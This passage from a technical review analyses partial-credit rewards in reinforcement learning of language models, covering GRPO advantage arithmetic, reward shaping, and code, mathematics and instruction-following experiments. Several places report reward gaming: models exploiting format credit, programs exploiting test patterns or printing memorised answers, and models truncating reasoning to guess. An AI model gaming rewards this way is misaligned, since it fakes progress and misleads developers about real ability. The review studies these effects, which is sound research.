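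One set of simulations used starting probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5 and changed only this inner product. The perfect output's vector was also longer than the middling one's, which makes its logit respond more strongly. The rates at the start of training follow from the rule above:

| Relation between perfect and middling output | Inner product | Rate for perfect | Rate for middling |
|---|---|---|---|
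| Opposed | −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Similar | 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

When the outputs are opposed, reinforcing the middling one directly suppresses the perfect one. Training stalls for longer, and from some starting points it never recovers, even though some parameter settings would make the perfect output almost certain. When the outputs are similar, the model can learn the perfect one by first learning the middling one. If they are similar enough, removing the partial credit prevents success, because discouraging the middling output also makes the perfect one less likely.

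Partial credit can trap a model or help it, depending partly on how much the partial solution has in common with the full one. A program that fails on one unusual input may need only a small repair, but a brute-force program that passes the small tests may have little in common with the fast algorithm that would pass them all. These cases can't be told apart from test results alone. Researchers have begun to measure gradients on code to see what models learn from partly correct programs.

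### What GRPO does to the size of a reward

The rescaling step in GRPO adds another complication:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains only two distinct scores, and a share p of the attempts has the higher one. The standard deviation is then the gap between the scores multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). The gap appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels:

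advantage of the higher score = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of the lower score = −√(p / (1 − p))

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives these formulas for scores of 0 and 1, but they hold for any two scores. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider the smallest case, a group of two attempts. Scores of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the scores.

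This largely removes the effect of the credit curve on problems that the model can't yet solve. The table shows the advantage of one half-finished attempt in a group of eight, both when the other seven fail completely and when six fail and one fully solves the problem.

| Credit curve | With seven failures | With six failures and a full solution |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (square) | 2.65 | 0.28 |
| Linear | 2.65 | 0.90 |
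| Concave (square root) | 2.65 | 1.31 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | −0.38 |

In the first column, a half solution gets 2.65 whether its credit is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.71. Credit of 0.01 would give almost the same result, and a full solution among seven failures would also get 2.65. A developer who sets partial credit low to encourage partial solutions only slightly therefore reinforces them as strongly as a lone full solution whenever no attempt in the group does better. The shape of the curve matters only when the group contains at least three distinct scores.

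*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that recommends lists of items and scores them by how many people named each item. When only one list in a group matches anything, it gets the same advantage whether one of 40 people named the matching item or all 40 did. In one run, training with these fractional scores diverged after about 850 steps. It worked on another model once the researchers controlled list length, so they regard the amplification of small scores as a worst case.

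Amplifying small differences is also risky when the scores contain errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as true quality plus noise. If attempts are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and dividing by the spread amplifies that noise. Leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity in a setting with dense, noisy rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and exact. Rubric scores from a model judge probably resemble the noisy case more than test results do.

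#### Three scores in one group

Suppose a group has one right answer that scores 1, one abstention that scores 0, and one wrong answer. If the wrong answer scores −1, the average is 0 and so is the abstention's advantage. If the wrong answer scores −3, the average falls to −0.67 and the standard deviation is 1.70, so the abstention's advantage becomes 0.67 / 1.70, or 0.39.

| Score for the wrong answer | Advantage: right | Advantage: abstention | Advantage: wrong |
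|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| −3 | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| −9 | 0.82 | 0.59 | −1.41 |

Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of attempts, which makes the middle figure 0.32. In both versions, tripling the penalty from 1 to 3 barely changes the update for the wrong answer. It mainly raises the figure for the abstention and lowers the figure for the right answer, and both approach 0.71 as the penalty grows without limit. A very large penalty therefore teaches the model to avoid mistakes while nearly removing the difference between answering correctly and declining to answer.

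Changing the score for abstaining also has side effects. *TIAR* (2026) describes a rule that gives a higher score for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong. This raises the group average, which lowers the advantage of the rare right answers to those questions. In a test, accuracy was only 0.76% lower than with an ordinary three-way reward, and a measure of correct abstention was 0.15% higher.

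#### Leaving out the division

One remedy is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. The half-finished attempt among seven failures then has an advantage of 0.22 under squared credit, 0.44 under linear credit and 0.62 under square-root credit, so the shape of the credit curve still affects training. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this, and according to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 did too.

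In their own experiments, however, a small model learning to call software tools made similar gains in correctness without the division but failed to learn the required format reliably. They propose scaling each kind of reward separately before adding them up. In a group of two attempts where one meets no requirements, the other then gets 1.41 if it meets two requirements and 0.71 if it meets one. This keeps separate requirements distinct, but it would not restore the curve within a single score, since each score still goes through the same division.

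### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

When every attempt in a group gets the same score, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Under all-or-nothing reward, this is the normal outcome on hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − q)^G.

| Chance of success per attempt | No success in 8 attempts | No success in 64 attempts |
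|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |

The main argument for partial credit is that a model can learn from differences between its failed attempts, and these differences appear in almost every group. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would need a great deal of sampling to learn from complete solutions alone. Shang and colleagues accept this argument despite their theorem. They cite earlier work in which a model almost never produced a full solution, and training it first with partial credit and then with all-or-nothing reward worked better than using all-or-nothing reward throughout.

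*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three methods by how they treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. When the standard deviation is zero, every attempt in the group earned the same reward, so none of the three methods can compare a right attempt with a wrong one.

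Easy problems also provide no training signal when every attempt is correct, because all the attempts receive the same score. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests adding artificial failures to these groups. Adding one failure to eight correct attempts gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.33, and adding more failures raises it further, but larger advantages did not improve performance. Threshold credit can cause saturation early, because once every attempt clears the pass mark, the score does not reward completing the rest of the task.

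Partial credit also has its strongest effect in groups with no complete solution, because the best partial attempt there receives all of the positive update. This helps when that attempt resembles a full solution, but when it is a dead end, training reinforces it just as strongly, and later groups contain even fewer attempts of other kinds.

### Credit for format

Credit for following a required format is an extreme example, because a response can earn it without making any progress on the problem. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse a reward with three levels: α for a right answer in the right format, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else. This is the same as giving every response γ, adding β − γ if the format is right, and adding another α − β if the answer is also right.

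The update to the model's reasoning then splits into two pulls. One is towards reasoning that leads to right answers, with a weight of

(α − β) × probability of a right answer

The other is towards reasoning that leads to correctly formatted answers, with a weight of

(β − γ) × probability of the right format

Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, so that format and accuracy count equally, as they do in *DeepSeek-R1*. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time and formats its answer correctly 90% of the time, the accuracy pull has a weight of 0.8 and the format pull has a weight of 0.9. If it solves a problem only 2% of the time but formats its answer correctly just as often, the weights are 0.02 and 0.9, so the format pull is weighted 45 times as heavily. Even with scores of 1, 0.1 and 0, which cut the format credit to a tenth of the total, the format pull has five times the weight of the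 accuracy pull on that problem. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model will tend to exploit the format credit on problems that are hard to solve and easy to format.

If every line of reasoning leads to a well-formatted answer, the format reward favors none of them, and the weights overstate the danger. The risk is greatest when some kinds of reasoning produce the format more reliably than others. For example, a short, shallow attempt may be less likely to run out of space before it reaches the answer box.

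Making the score for a wrong but well-formatted answer negative does not by itself remove the incentive to use the format, because only the differences between the three scores affect training. Scores of 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 train the model in the same way as 2, 1 and 0. The incentive disappears only if a wrong answer scores the same with or without the format.

Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing each part of the reward by the model's current success rate at it. In the example with a 2% success rate, the extra credit for a right answer becomes 1 / 0.02, or 50, and the credit for format becomes 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The two pulls then have equal weight. But the developer has to estimate the success rates from sampled attempts, and the correction can't be computed if none of the attempts is right.

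Liu and colleagues observed a related problem. When one goal is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the reward weights. GRPO's rescaling is one possible explanation. If no attempt in a group is right but some have the correct format, the group has only two distinct scores, and rescaling cancels the weight on format. They had more success giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a set level. This removes the incentive to pursue format alone, but every attempt in a group of wrong answers again scores zero.

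### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers studied a version of this trade-off long before language models. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a well-known failure from 1998, in which a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards its goal learned to ride in circles. It gained reward each time it approached the goal and lost none when it turned away.

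Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives every state of the task a number Φ, called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Riding towards the goal now earns a reward, and riding away gives it back. The theorem establishes that adding these rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. It also shows that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless something more is known about the task.

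The reason is easiest to see with γ equal to 1. Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards over a whole attempt come to

Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

All attempts at one task begin in the same state. If the final potential is also the same for all of them, each attempt's total reward changes by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The usual choice is to set the final potential to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this condition, which applies to tasks that end, to a 2017 paper by Grześ rather than to the original theorem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step removes the potential added by the step before it, but no step follows the last one, so any potential it added stays in the total.

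Ordinary partial credit is potential that stays in the total reward. Take a task with ten parts, a true reward of 1 for finishing all of them, and a potential equal to the share completed. Under proper shaping, an attempt that finishes five parts earns 0.5 along the way and loses 0.5 when it ends, for a total of zero. With linear credit it keeps the 0.5. Now compare a safe plan that always completes half the task with an ambitious one that completes all of it 40% of the time. Shaping favors the ambitious plan, with average totals of 0 for the safe plan and 0.4 for the ambitious one, while linear credit favors the safe plan, 0.5 to 0.4. If half-finished work is worth half as much, linear credit is the true goal, and there is no other goal whose best policy needs protecting. The theorem matters when only complete work has value and the partial credit is there to help the model learn.

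When a method gives each finished attempt a single score, requiring the final potential to be zero removes the benefit of partial credit along with the risk. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if reaching the goal is the only source of true reward and the final potential is zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same total. Under GRPO, a group made up only of these attempts would give no learning signal. Partial credit helps on hard problems because it ranks failed attempts, but that ranking can also make a safe failure preferable to a risky attempt at success. The paper's method drops the condition, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

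Proper shaping can still help an algorithm that uses rewards step by step, because it rewards a useful early step immediately. GRPO's rescaling can interfere even in this case. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that receive an added reward at each of many steps. The total shaping reward may be small and bounded, but if every attempt fails, it can account for most of the differences in reward within the group. Dividing by the spread then makes the shaping rewards the main influence on the update, however little weight the developer gave them.

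The 1999 theorem covers which policy is best, but not whether training will find it. Shang and colleagues show that a reward can slow learning even when it ranks every policy correctly, and can speed learning up even when it gets the ranking wrong.

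## Training experiments: partial credit in code and mathematics

Code is convenient for testing these predictions because the same unit tests can supply either an all-or-nothing reward or a pass-rate reward. Researchers can train one copy of a model with each reward, then count how many of each copy's programs pass every test.

### Pass-rate reward against all-or-nothing reward

Li and colleagues made this comparison with three open models: two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the models on 3,521 contest-style problems from two public collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and tested them on 403 others. Every run lasted 768 updates, each based on 64 problems with 16 attempts per problem. All other settings stayed the same when the reward changed.

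All three models were trained with GRPO, and the comparison was repeated on one of them with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts in its group. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the group's spread, so the size of a reward still matters when a group contains only two distinct scores.

The results use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. The figures are percentages.

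| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, models trained with the two rewards score within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons, and those trained with all-or-nothing reward are 2.2 points ahead in the fourth. With 16 attempts, models trained with all-or-nothing reward are ahead in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

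A two-point gap is only about eight test problems, and the results have no error bars. In the first comparison, the model trained with all-or-nothing reward solved 15 problems that the model trained with pass-rate reward missed, and missed 8 that the other model solved. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. The claim that pass-rate reward lowers pass@16 therefore depends on four comparisons agreeing, and all four use the same test problems. There is stronger evidence that pass-rate reward brings no large gain.

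Partial credit also did not lead the model to solve a new set of problems. In the first comparison, the two trained models had the same result on 97% of the training problems: both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97 problems, one model solved 52 and the other solved 45.

Pass-rate reward sped up early training under GRPO, but the lead shrank over time and was smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that the two methods differ because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which enlarges the updates from partly correct programs when full solutions are rare.

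They also tried two variants on the first model. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%, no better than the plain pass rate. Using pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and all-or-nothing reward for the rest produced 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the results of all-or-nothing reward throughout, so the early partial credit made no lasting difference.

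### Where the updates point

Li and colleagues ruled out the explanation that pass-rate reward made little difference because programs tend to pass all of a problem's tests or none. Among groups whose scores differed, 77.5% contained at least three distinct scores, so GRPO's rescaling also did not cancel the credit curve in most of these groups.

They then tested whether the updates moved the model toward correct programs. They took a model from early in pass-rate training and selected 392 problems on which each of its 16 attempts failed at least one test, but for which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could write a fully correct program. One small GRPO update based on the failed attempts barely changed the probability of the correct program. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group of attempts, the update made the correct program clearly more likely under both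 rewards.

All-or-nothing reward gives no update for groups like these. Pass-rate reward gives one, but it has little effect on the probability of a correct solution. Testing the attempts one at a time showed that some made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled. This differs from the stall in the theorem on middling outputs, where a single mediocre output crowds out the best one.

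To find the source of the conflict, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. Some failures were nearly correct, using essentially the right method and needing a small repair. Others took a wrong approach, using a different algorithm, exploiting patterns in the tests, or running far too slowly. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems, and on 116 of those (36.5%) the best-scoring wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring nearly correct program. On 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), the update reinforced a wrong approach while discouraging a nearly correct program.

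In one problem, a program must compute a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the original grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplies all the entries together and then divides by each one. It passes 84% of the tests before the huge numbers make it run out of time. A program with the right method but one logical error can pass fewer tests and therefore get a lower reward.

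The two percentages differ in reliability. When Li and colleagues changed the judge's instructions and used GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the wrong approach scored higher on 28.8% to 37.4% of mixed problems. The share with conflicting updates varied more, from 21.5% to 57.5%, and the headline figure is at the top of that range. Nearly correct programs scored at least as well as wrong approaches on about two-thirds of the mixed problems, so the pass rate gives some information about which failures are promising. The probe also follows only one correct program per problem for one step, so it could miss progress towards a different solution.

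### Making easy tests count for less

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, blame the way a plain pass rate counts tests. If a suite has many easy tests and a few hard ones, a program can earn most of the credit without handling the cases that make the problem difficult. Their method starts by giving each test a weight of

exp(−2 × share of the model's current attempts that pass the test)

It then divides this weight by a measure of how many other tests have a similar pass rate, so that the easy tests in a cluster share credit.

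Suppose a suite has ten tests: eight easy ones that 90% of attempts pass and two hard ones that 10% pass. A program that passes only the eight easy tests earns 0.80 under a plain pass rate. Weighting the tests by difficulty reduces this to 0.45, and also dividing each test's weight by the size of its cluster reduces it to 0.17. If programs usually pass the easy tests first, the credit curve is convex. The curve changes during training because the method recalculates the weights for each group.

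VeRPO also adds an all-or-nothing score for the whole test suite, and it subtracts group averages without dividing by the spread. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 problems. Compared with GRPO and all-or-nothing reward, VeRPO raised average pass@1 by 1.26 points when the model wrote one program per problem. When the model could revise its program over four turns, the average gain was 3.13 points, and the gain on problems from the contest site Codeforces was 8.83 points.

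Partial credit accounts for only some of that. The table gives pass@1 in the four-turn setting on Codeforces and two other benchmarks.

| Training reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, standard GRPO | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| All-or-nothing, with VeRPO's other changes | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| The same, plus plain pass rate | 44.34 | 32.00 | 35.75 |
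| The same, plus difficulty weights alone | 43.15 | 30.57 | 35.11 |
| The same, plus VeRPO's full weights | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

The "other changes" are leaving out the division and giving slightly less reward to solutions that take more turns. They produce about 3 of the 8.83 points on Codeforces. Adding a plain pass rate produces about one more point, while adding VeRPO's full weights instead produces nearly six. This fits Li and colleagues' results, since neither a plain pass rate nor simple difficulty weighting helped much in either experiment. Stopping clusters of easy tests from dominating the score did help here, and Li and colleagues' weighted variant did not include that step. The experiments also differ in model, data and number of turns, so the step may not fully explain the different results.

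### Models that almost never pass every test

Partial credit should help most when complete solutions are too rare to reinforce. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests this with DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems that includes families the model could not solve before training, even in many attempts. Li and colleagues report starting with pass-rate reward and then switching to all-or-nothing reward. After a long period of near-zero reward, the model's accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%.

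Li and colleagues saw no gain from the same schedule, but their models could already solve many of the problems. The DELTA researchers also tried replaying earlier attempts and ordering problems by difficulty, so the warm-up may not account for all of the improvement.

Very small models can have trouble writing a program that runs at all. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, looked at how code models fail on contest-style problems and found that about a quarter of the failures printed nothing. A program that computes the right number and forgets to print it earns the same zero as a syntax error under both pass-rate and all-or-nothing reward. They therefore gave credit in stages:

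- 0.2 if the program is valid Python
- 0.4 if it also runs without an error
- 0.6 if it also prints something
- 0.6 + 0.4 × (share of tests passed) if it passes any tests

They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using PPO, an older algorithm that estimates an attempt's expected score with a second network instead of a group average. The trial had only 20 prompts. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one prompt (5%), up from none.

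A follow-up with 100 prompts, Sijwali and Saha's *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)* (2026), compared reward schedules. The model trained first with all-or-nothing reward and then with partial credit wrote valid Python for 63% of prompts and passed at least one test on 9%. All-or-nothing reward throughout left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning, and with partial credit from the start it wrote valid Python for only 27% of prompts. Partial credit helped only when it followed all-or-nothing reward, the reverse of the order used for DELTA.

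Neither study shows that the model learned to solve problems. Under the staged rule, a program that prints a single arbitrary character earns 0.6. The clearest improvement was in valid syntax, which the rule rewards directly.

### Staircase credit and slow programs

Partial credit could also change what kind of program a model writes. A slow program often passes tests with small inputs but runs out of time on large ones. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used this difference to set six pass marks, and trained a separate model with each. The loosest required a program to pass every test with an input shorter than 100 characters. The next four raised that limit tenfold each time, up to a million characters, and the strictest required a program to pass every test.

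On hard problems, the looser marks led to more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, and the stricter marks led to more wrong answers. The share of problems solved was almost the same under both. The pattern held for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, although the smaller model already showed the trade-off on medium problems.

Two problems show how the models' behaviour differed. In one, horizontal bars fall down a grid. The model trained with the most lenient scoring tried an efficient method, then switched to a slow simulation when that failed, and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained to pass every test kept adjusting an efficient but incorrect method and failed all five. The other problem asks for a very large palindrome divisible by a given number. The model trained with lenient scoring submitted a brute-force search that timed out every time, while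 the model trained to pass every test found a fast method and solved the problem in one of five attempts.

The researchers then replaced the separate pass marks with a staircase that gives one-sixth of the credit for each mark a program clears, so the staircase score equals the average of the six all-or-nothing rewards. A program that clears one mark also clears all the looser ones. A program that clears only the three loosest marks scores 1 under three of the all-or-nothing rewards and 0 under the other three, so its staircase score is 0.5.

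To see what this does to the best policy, they analysed a simplified form of training that charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. If β sets the size of that charge, the best policy gives each program a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

With β at 0.5, the reward for a single pass mark multiplies a program's starting probability by 7.4 if the program clears the mark and by 1 if it fails. The staircase multiplies the starting probability of a program that clears three of the six marks by exp(0.5 / 0.5), or 2.7, which is the geometric mean of three factors of 7.4 and three factors of 1. Every program's staircase factor is the geometric mean of its six single-mark factors in this way, so the staircase's best policy is the geometric mean of the six separate best policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.

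This suggests why the staircase did not raise the final solve rate. The staircase combines the same test results differently but adds no information about why a program failed. In the experiment with the larger model, it gave a smoother training signal but ended with the same trade-off between slow programs and wrong ones. A continuous version did slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues present the calculation as intuition rather than proof, because their training had no such penalty.

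They also gave the model more information, showing it its failed program and statistics on the tests, and trained it to repair the program. Across the whole benchmark, the larger model's pass@1 was 62.6%, compared with 61.2% for a control that had the same number of extra attempts without this information. Gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent.

### What developers chose

*MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a reasoning model, describes a reward based on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics. The Olympiad awards points for each subtask whose tests a program passes, as *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) explains. MiMo's developers sorted tests into difficulty levels by how often models passed them. Under their strict scheme, a program earns a level's credit only if it passes every test at that level and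 all easier levels, so the reward is a staircase like the one above. A softer scheme gives credit for individual tests. Li and colleagues note that the report evaluates this reward only briefly, as one part of a larger training method.

Agentica and Together AI gave no partial credit when they trained DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a model for competitive programming. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that the model earned a reward only if its program passed all the sampled tests within a time limit. This was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests, or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. If the reward were the fraction of tests passed, a program that printed memorised answers to three of ten tests would earn 0.3. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* also describes an outcome-based reward.

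*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) instead rewards the share of hidden tests a program passes, and the model revises its program after seeing one failed public test. Hiding the scored tests makes it harder to earn credit with memorised answers, but a slow program can still pass many of them.

### Mathematics: credit for progress along a reference solution

A mathematics problem usually comes with one final answer to check, so a developer who wants to give partial credit must measure something else. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* uses a worked solution, which a language model breaks into intermediate results, recording which ones depend on which. Each attempt is divided into four equal chunks. At the end of each chunk, a language-model judge reads the attempt so far and counts how many of the intermediate results it has reached. The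 reward for a chunk is the increase in this count, so a chunk that makes no progress earns no reward even if later chunks succeed.

An intermediate result also counts as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. For a solution with nine intermediate results, including the answer, one attempt might reach six and then go wrong, while another finds the answer by a different route that includes only four of them, counting the answer. Counting matches alone would give the first 0.67 and the second 0.44, but the extra rule gives the second full marks.

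This reward has the same best policy as an all-or-nothing reward. The chunk rewards add up to the final count, which reaches its maximum only if the attempt finds the answer. A policy that always finds the answer therefore gets the highest possible average under both rewards, and no other policy does.

The proof assumes that such a policy exists. If none does, the ambitious plan that succeeds 40% of the time can earn less on average than the safe one that always gets halfway, as it does under linear credit. Failed attempts keep their credit under this method, unlike under potential-based shaping. But in most of the experiments, the researchers added an all-or-nothing reward to the progress reward. If each has a maximum of 1, the ambitious plan then earns 0.8 on average and the safe one still earns 0.5.

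#### What the experiments gained

The main theoretical advantage of partial credit is a clearer training signal on long tasks. If a task has n parts and the model gets each right with probability p, the update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2) under all-or-nothing reward. With one progress score for the whole attempt, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, under some conditions on how the parts depend on each other. If p is 0.8, going from 8 parts to 24 makes the ratio about six times smaller under all-or-nothing reward and 1.7 times smaller with a progress score.

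Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic word problems show a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, by number of operations required.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Progress, one score per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Progress, a score for each chunk | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

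Scoring each chunk did best on the longer problems, but on the shortest ones it did worse than giving one score per attempt and slightly worse than all-or-nothing reward. The gain also depended on two other parts of the method. On problems with 24 operations, the success rate fell from 19.1% to 6.3% without the added all-or-nothing reward, and to 7.1% with GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards, both close to the rate before training. According to the researchers, the all-or-nothing reward helps the model learn to format its answers and finish within the token limit.

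Results on ordinary competition mathematics were mixed. Qwen3-4B had a higher pass@1 than with all-or-nothing GRPO on held-out problems (45.9% versus 44.1%) and the 2025 HMMT contest (37.9% versus 35.4%), but a lower one on the 2025 AIME contest (53.5% versus 56.0%).

The method helped more on 382 problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. The researchers trained the models with a limit of 4,096 tokens and tested them with a limit of 16,384. All-or-nothing GRPO left pass@1 at 0.4% and pass@8 at 2.3%, the same as before training. Progress credit raised them to 3.5% and 14.8%, or to 2.1% and 9.3% without the rule that credits shortcuts. The models appear to have been trained on these same problems, so the figures may overstate the gain on new ones.

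Doubling the training limit to 8,192 tokens led the model to cut its reasoning short and guess the answer. At the shorter limit, the model never succeeded in training, so all of its reward came from intermediate results. The researchers hypothesize that the longer limit made some problems solvable and so created pressure to answer before running out of space.

### When partial credit helps

The word-problem experiments help show the effect of the starting success rate because they vary the difficulty while keeping the model and method the same. If all problems in a set were equally hard, a group of 16 attempts would contain no success about 10% of the time at a starting rate of 13.4%, and about 40% of the time at 5.6%. All-or-nothing reward worked well at the higher rate and barely worked at the lower one. DELTA is a more extreme case because all-or-nothing reward had nothing to reinforce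 at the start on its unsolved families.

Partial credit can help when a model rarely succeeds, but only if the tests reward progress that leads to a solution. A correct intermediate result in a word problem is usually needed for the answer, but a program may pass 84% of its tests only because most of the inputs are small. This may explain why rewarding the plain pass rate helped so little with code while a reweighted version helped more, although researchers have not yet compared good and bad test suites on the same model and problems.

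The effect of partial credit can also depend on the measure. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on pass@1 in three of their four comparisons, but partial credit did worse on pass@16 in all four. One possible reason is that partial credit makes a model's attempts more alike, which matters little when the model has one try and more when it has sixteen. By contrast, progress credit raised pass@8 by 12.5 points on the hardest mathematics problems and pass@1 by only 3.1. Wang and colleagues report only pass@1, so VeRPO's gains may not carry over to a system that samples many programs and uses tests to choose among them.

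## Training experiments: instructions with several requirements

A request might specify three paragraphs, no mention of price and a question at the end. A grader can check each requirement separately, so researchers can see whether a model has stopped attempting one of them. This is harder to see in code, because a failed test rarely corresponds to one part of the task.

### An easy requirement and a hard one

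Shang and colleagues used instructions like these to check their theorem about common, mediocre outputs. They added the same two requirements to each of 4,000 prompts from a public collection. The requirements came from IFBench, a benchmark of writing constraints that a program can verify. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two rewards. Linear credit gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for meeting both.

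In one pair of requirements, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The untrained model started with a verb much more often than it followed the alphabet rule. It learned only to start with a verb when trained with linear credit, but could learn both requirements with all-or-nothing reward. In another pair, the response had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put every word on a new line. The model met both requirements about equally often before training, and it learned both under either reward. Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B behaved similarly with other pairs.

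GRPO's arithmetic may explain this. Each update used 96 attempts per prompt. Suppose 60 meet only the easy requirement, 35 meet neither, and one meets both.

| Attempt | Number in group | Advantage, linear credit | Advantage, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both | 1 | 2.71 | 9.75 |
| Meets only the easy one | 60 | 0.71 | −0.10 |
| Meets neither | 35 | −1.29 | −0.10 |

With linear credit, the 60 half-successes together get about 16 times the weight of the one complete success. All-or-nothing reward more than triples the advantage of the complete success and slightly discourages everything else.

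If no attempt meets both requirements, however, the model learns nothing from all-or-nothing reward. In the experiment where models trained with linear credit learned only the easier requirement, about half the runs with all-or-nothing reward learned both requirements and the rest learned neither. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. A developer who can afford only one run is therefore choosing between linear credit, which reliably teaches one requirement, and all-or-nothing reward, which has roughly even odds of teaching both or neither.

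Linear credit doesn't always fail when the model starts out meeting one requirement much more often than the other. In an appendix, Shang and colleagues describe a model that learned to use every standard punctuation mark and include at least seven names from a list, with either linear credit or all-or-nothing reward. Another pair of requirements was to start the response with a verb and to count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of seven. The model learned both with linear credit but neither with all-or-nothing reward. The researchers say this often happens when the model almost never meets both requirements at the start.

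In two of the pairs, the easy requirement was to start with a verb. Linear credit failed in one and succeeded in the other, so the difference must come from the harder requirement. One possible reason is that the model can add the multiples of seven, a short, fixed sequence, to any response, while the alphabet rule constrains every word. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and published those with representative behaviour, so the experiments show that each outcome can happen but not how often.

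### Longer instructions

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards on instructions with more requirements. Its benchmark has 1,645 conversations with criteria written by experts, averaging six to ten per conversation depending on the category. He, Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards: all-or-nothing, the share of criteria met (linear credit), and an equal mix of the two. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

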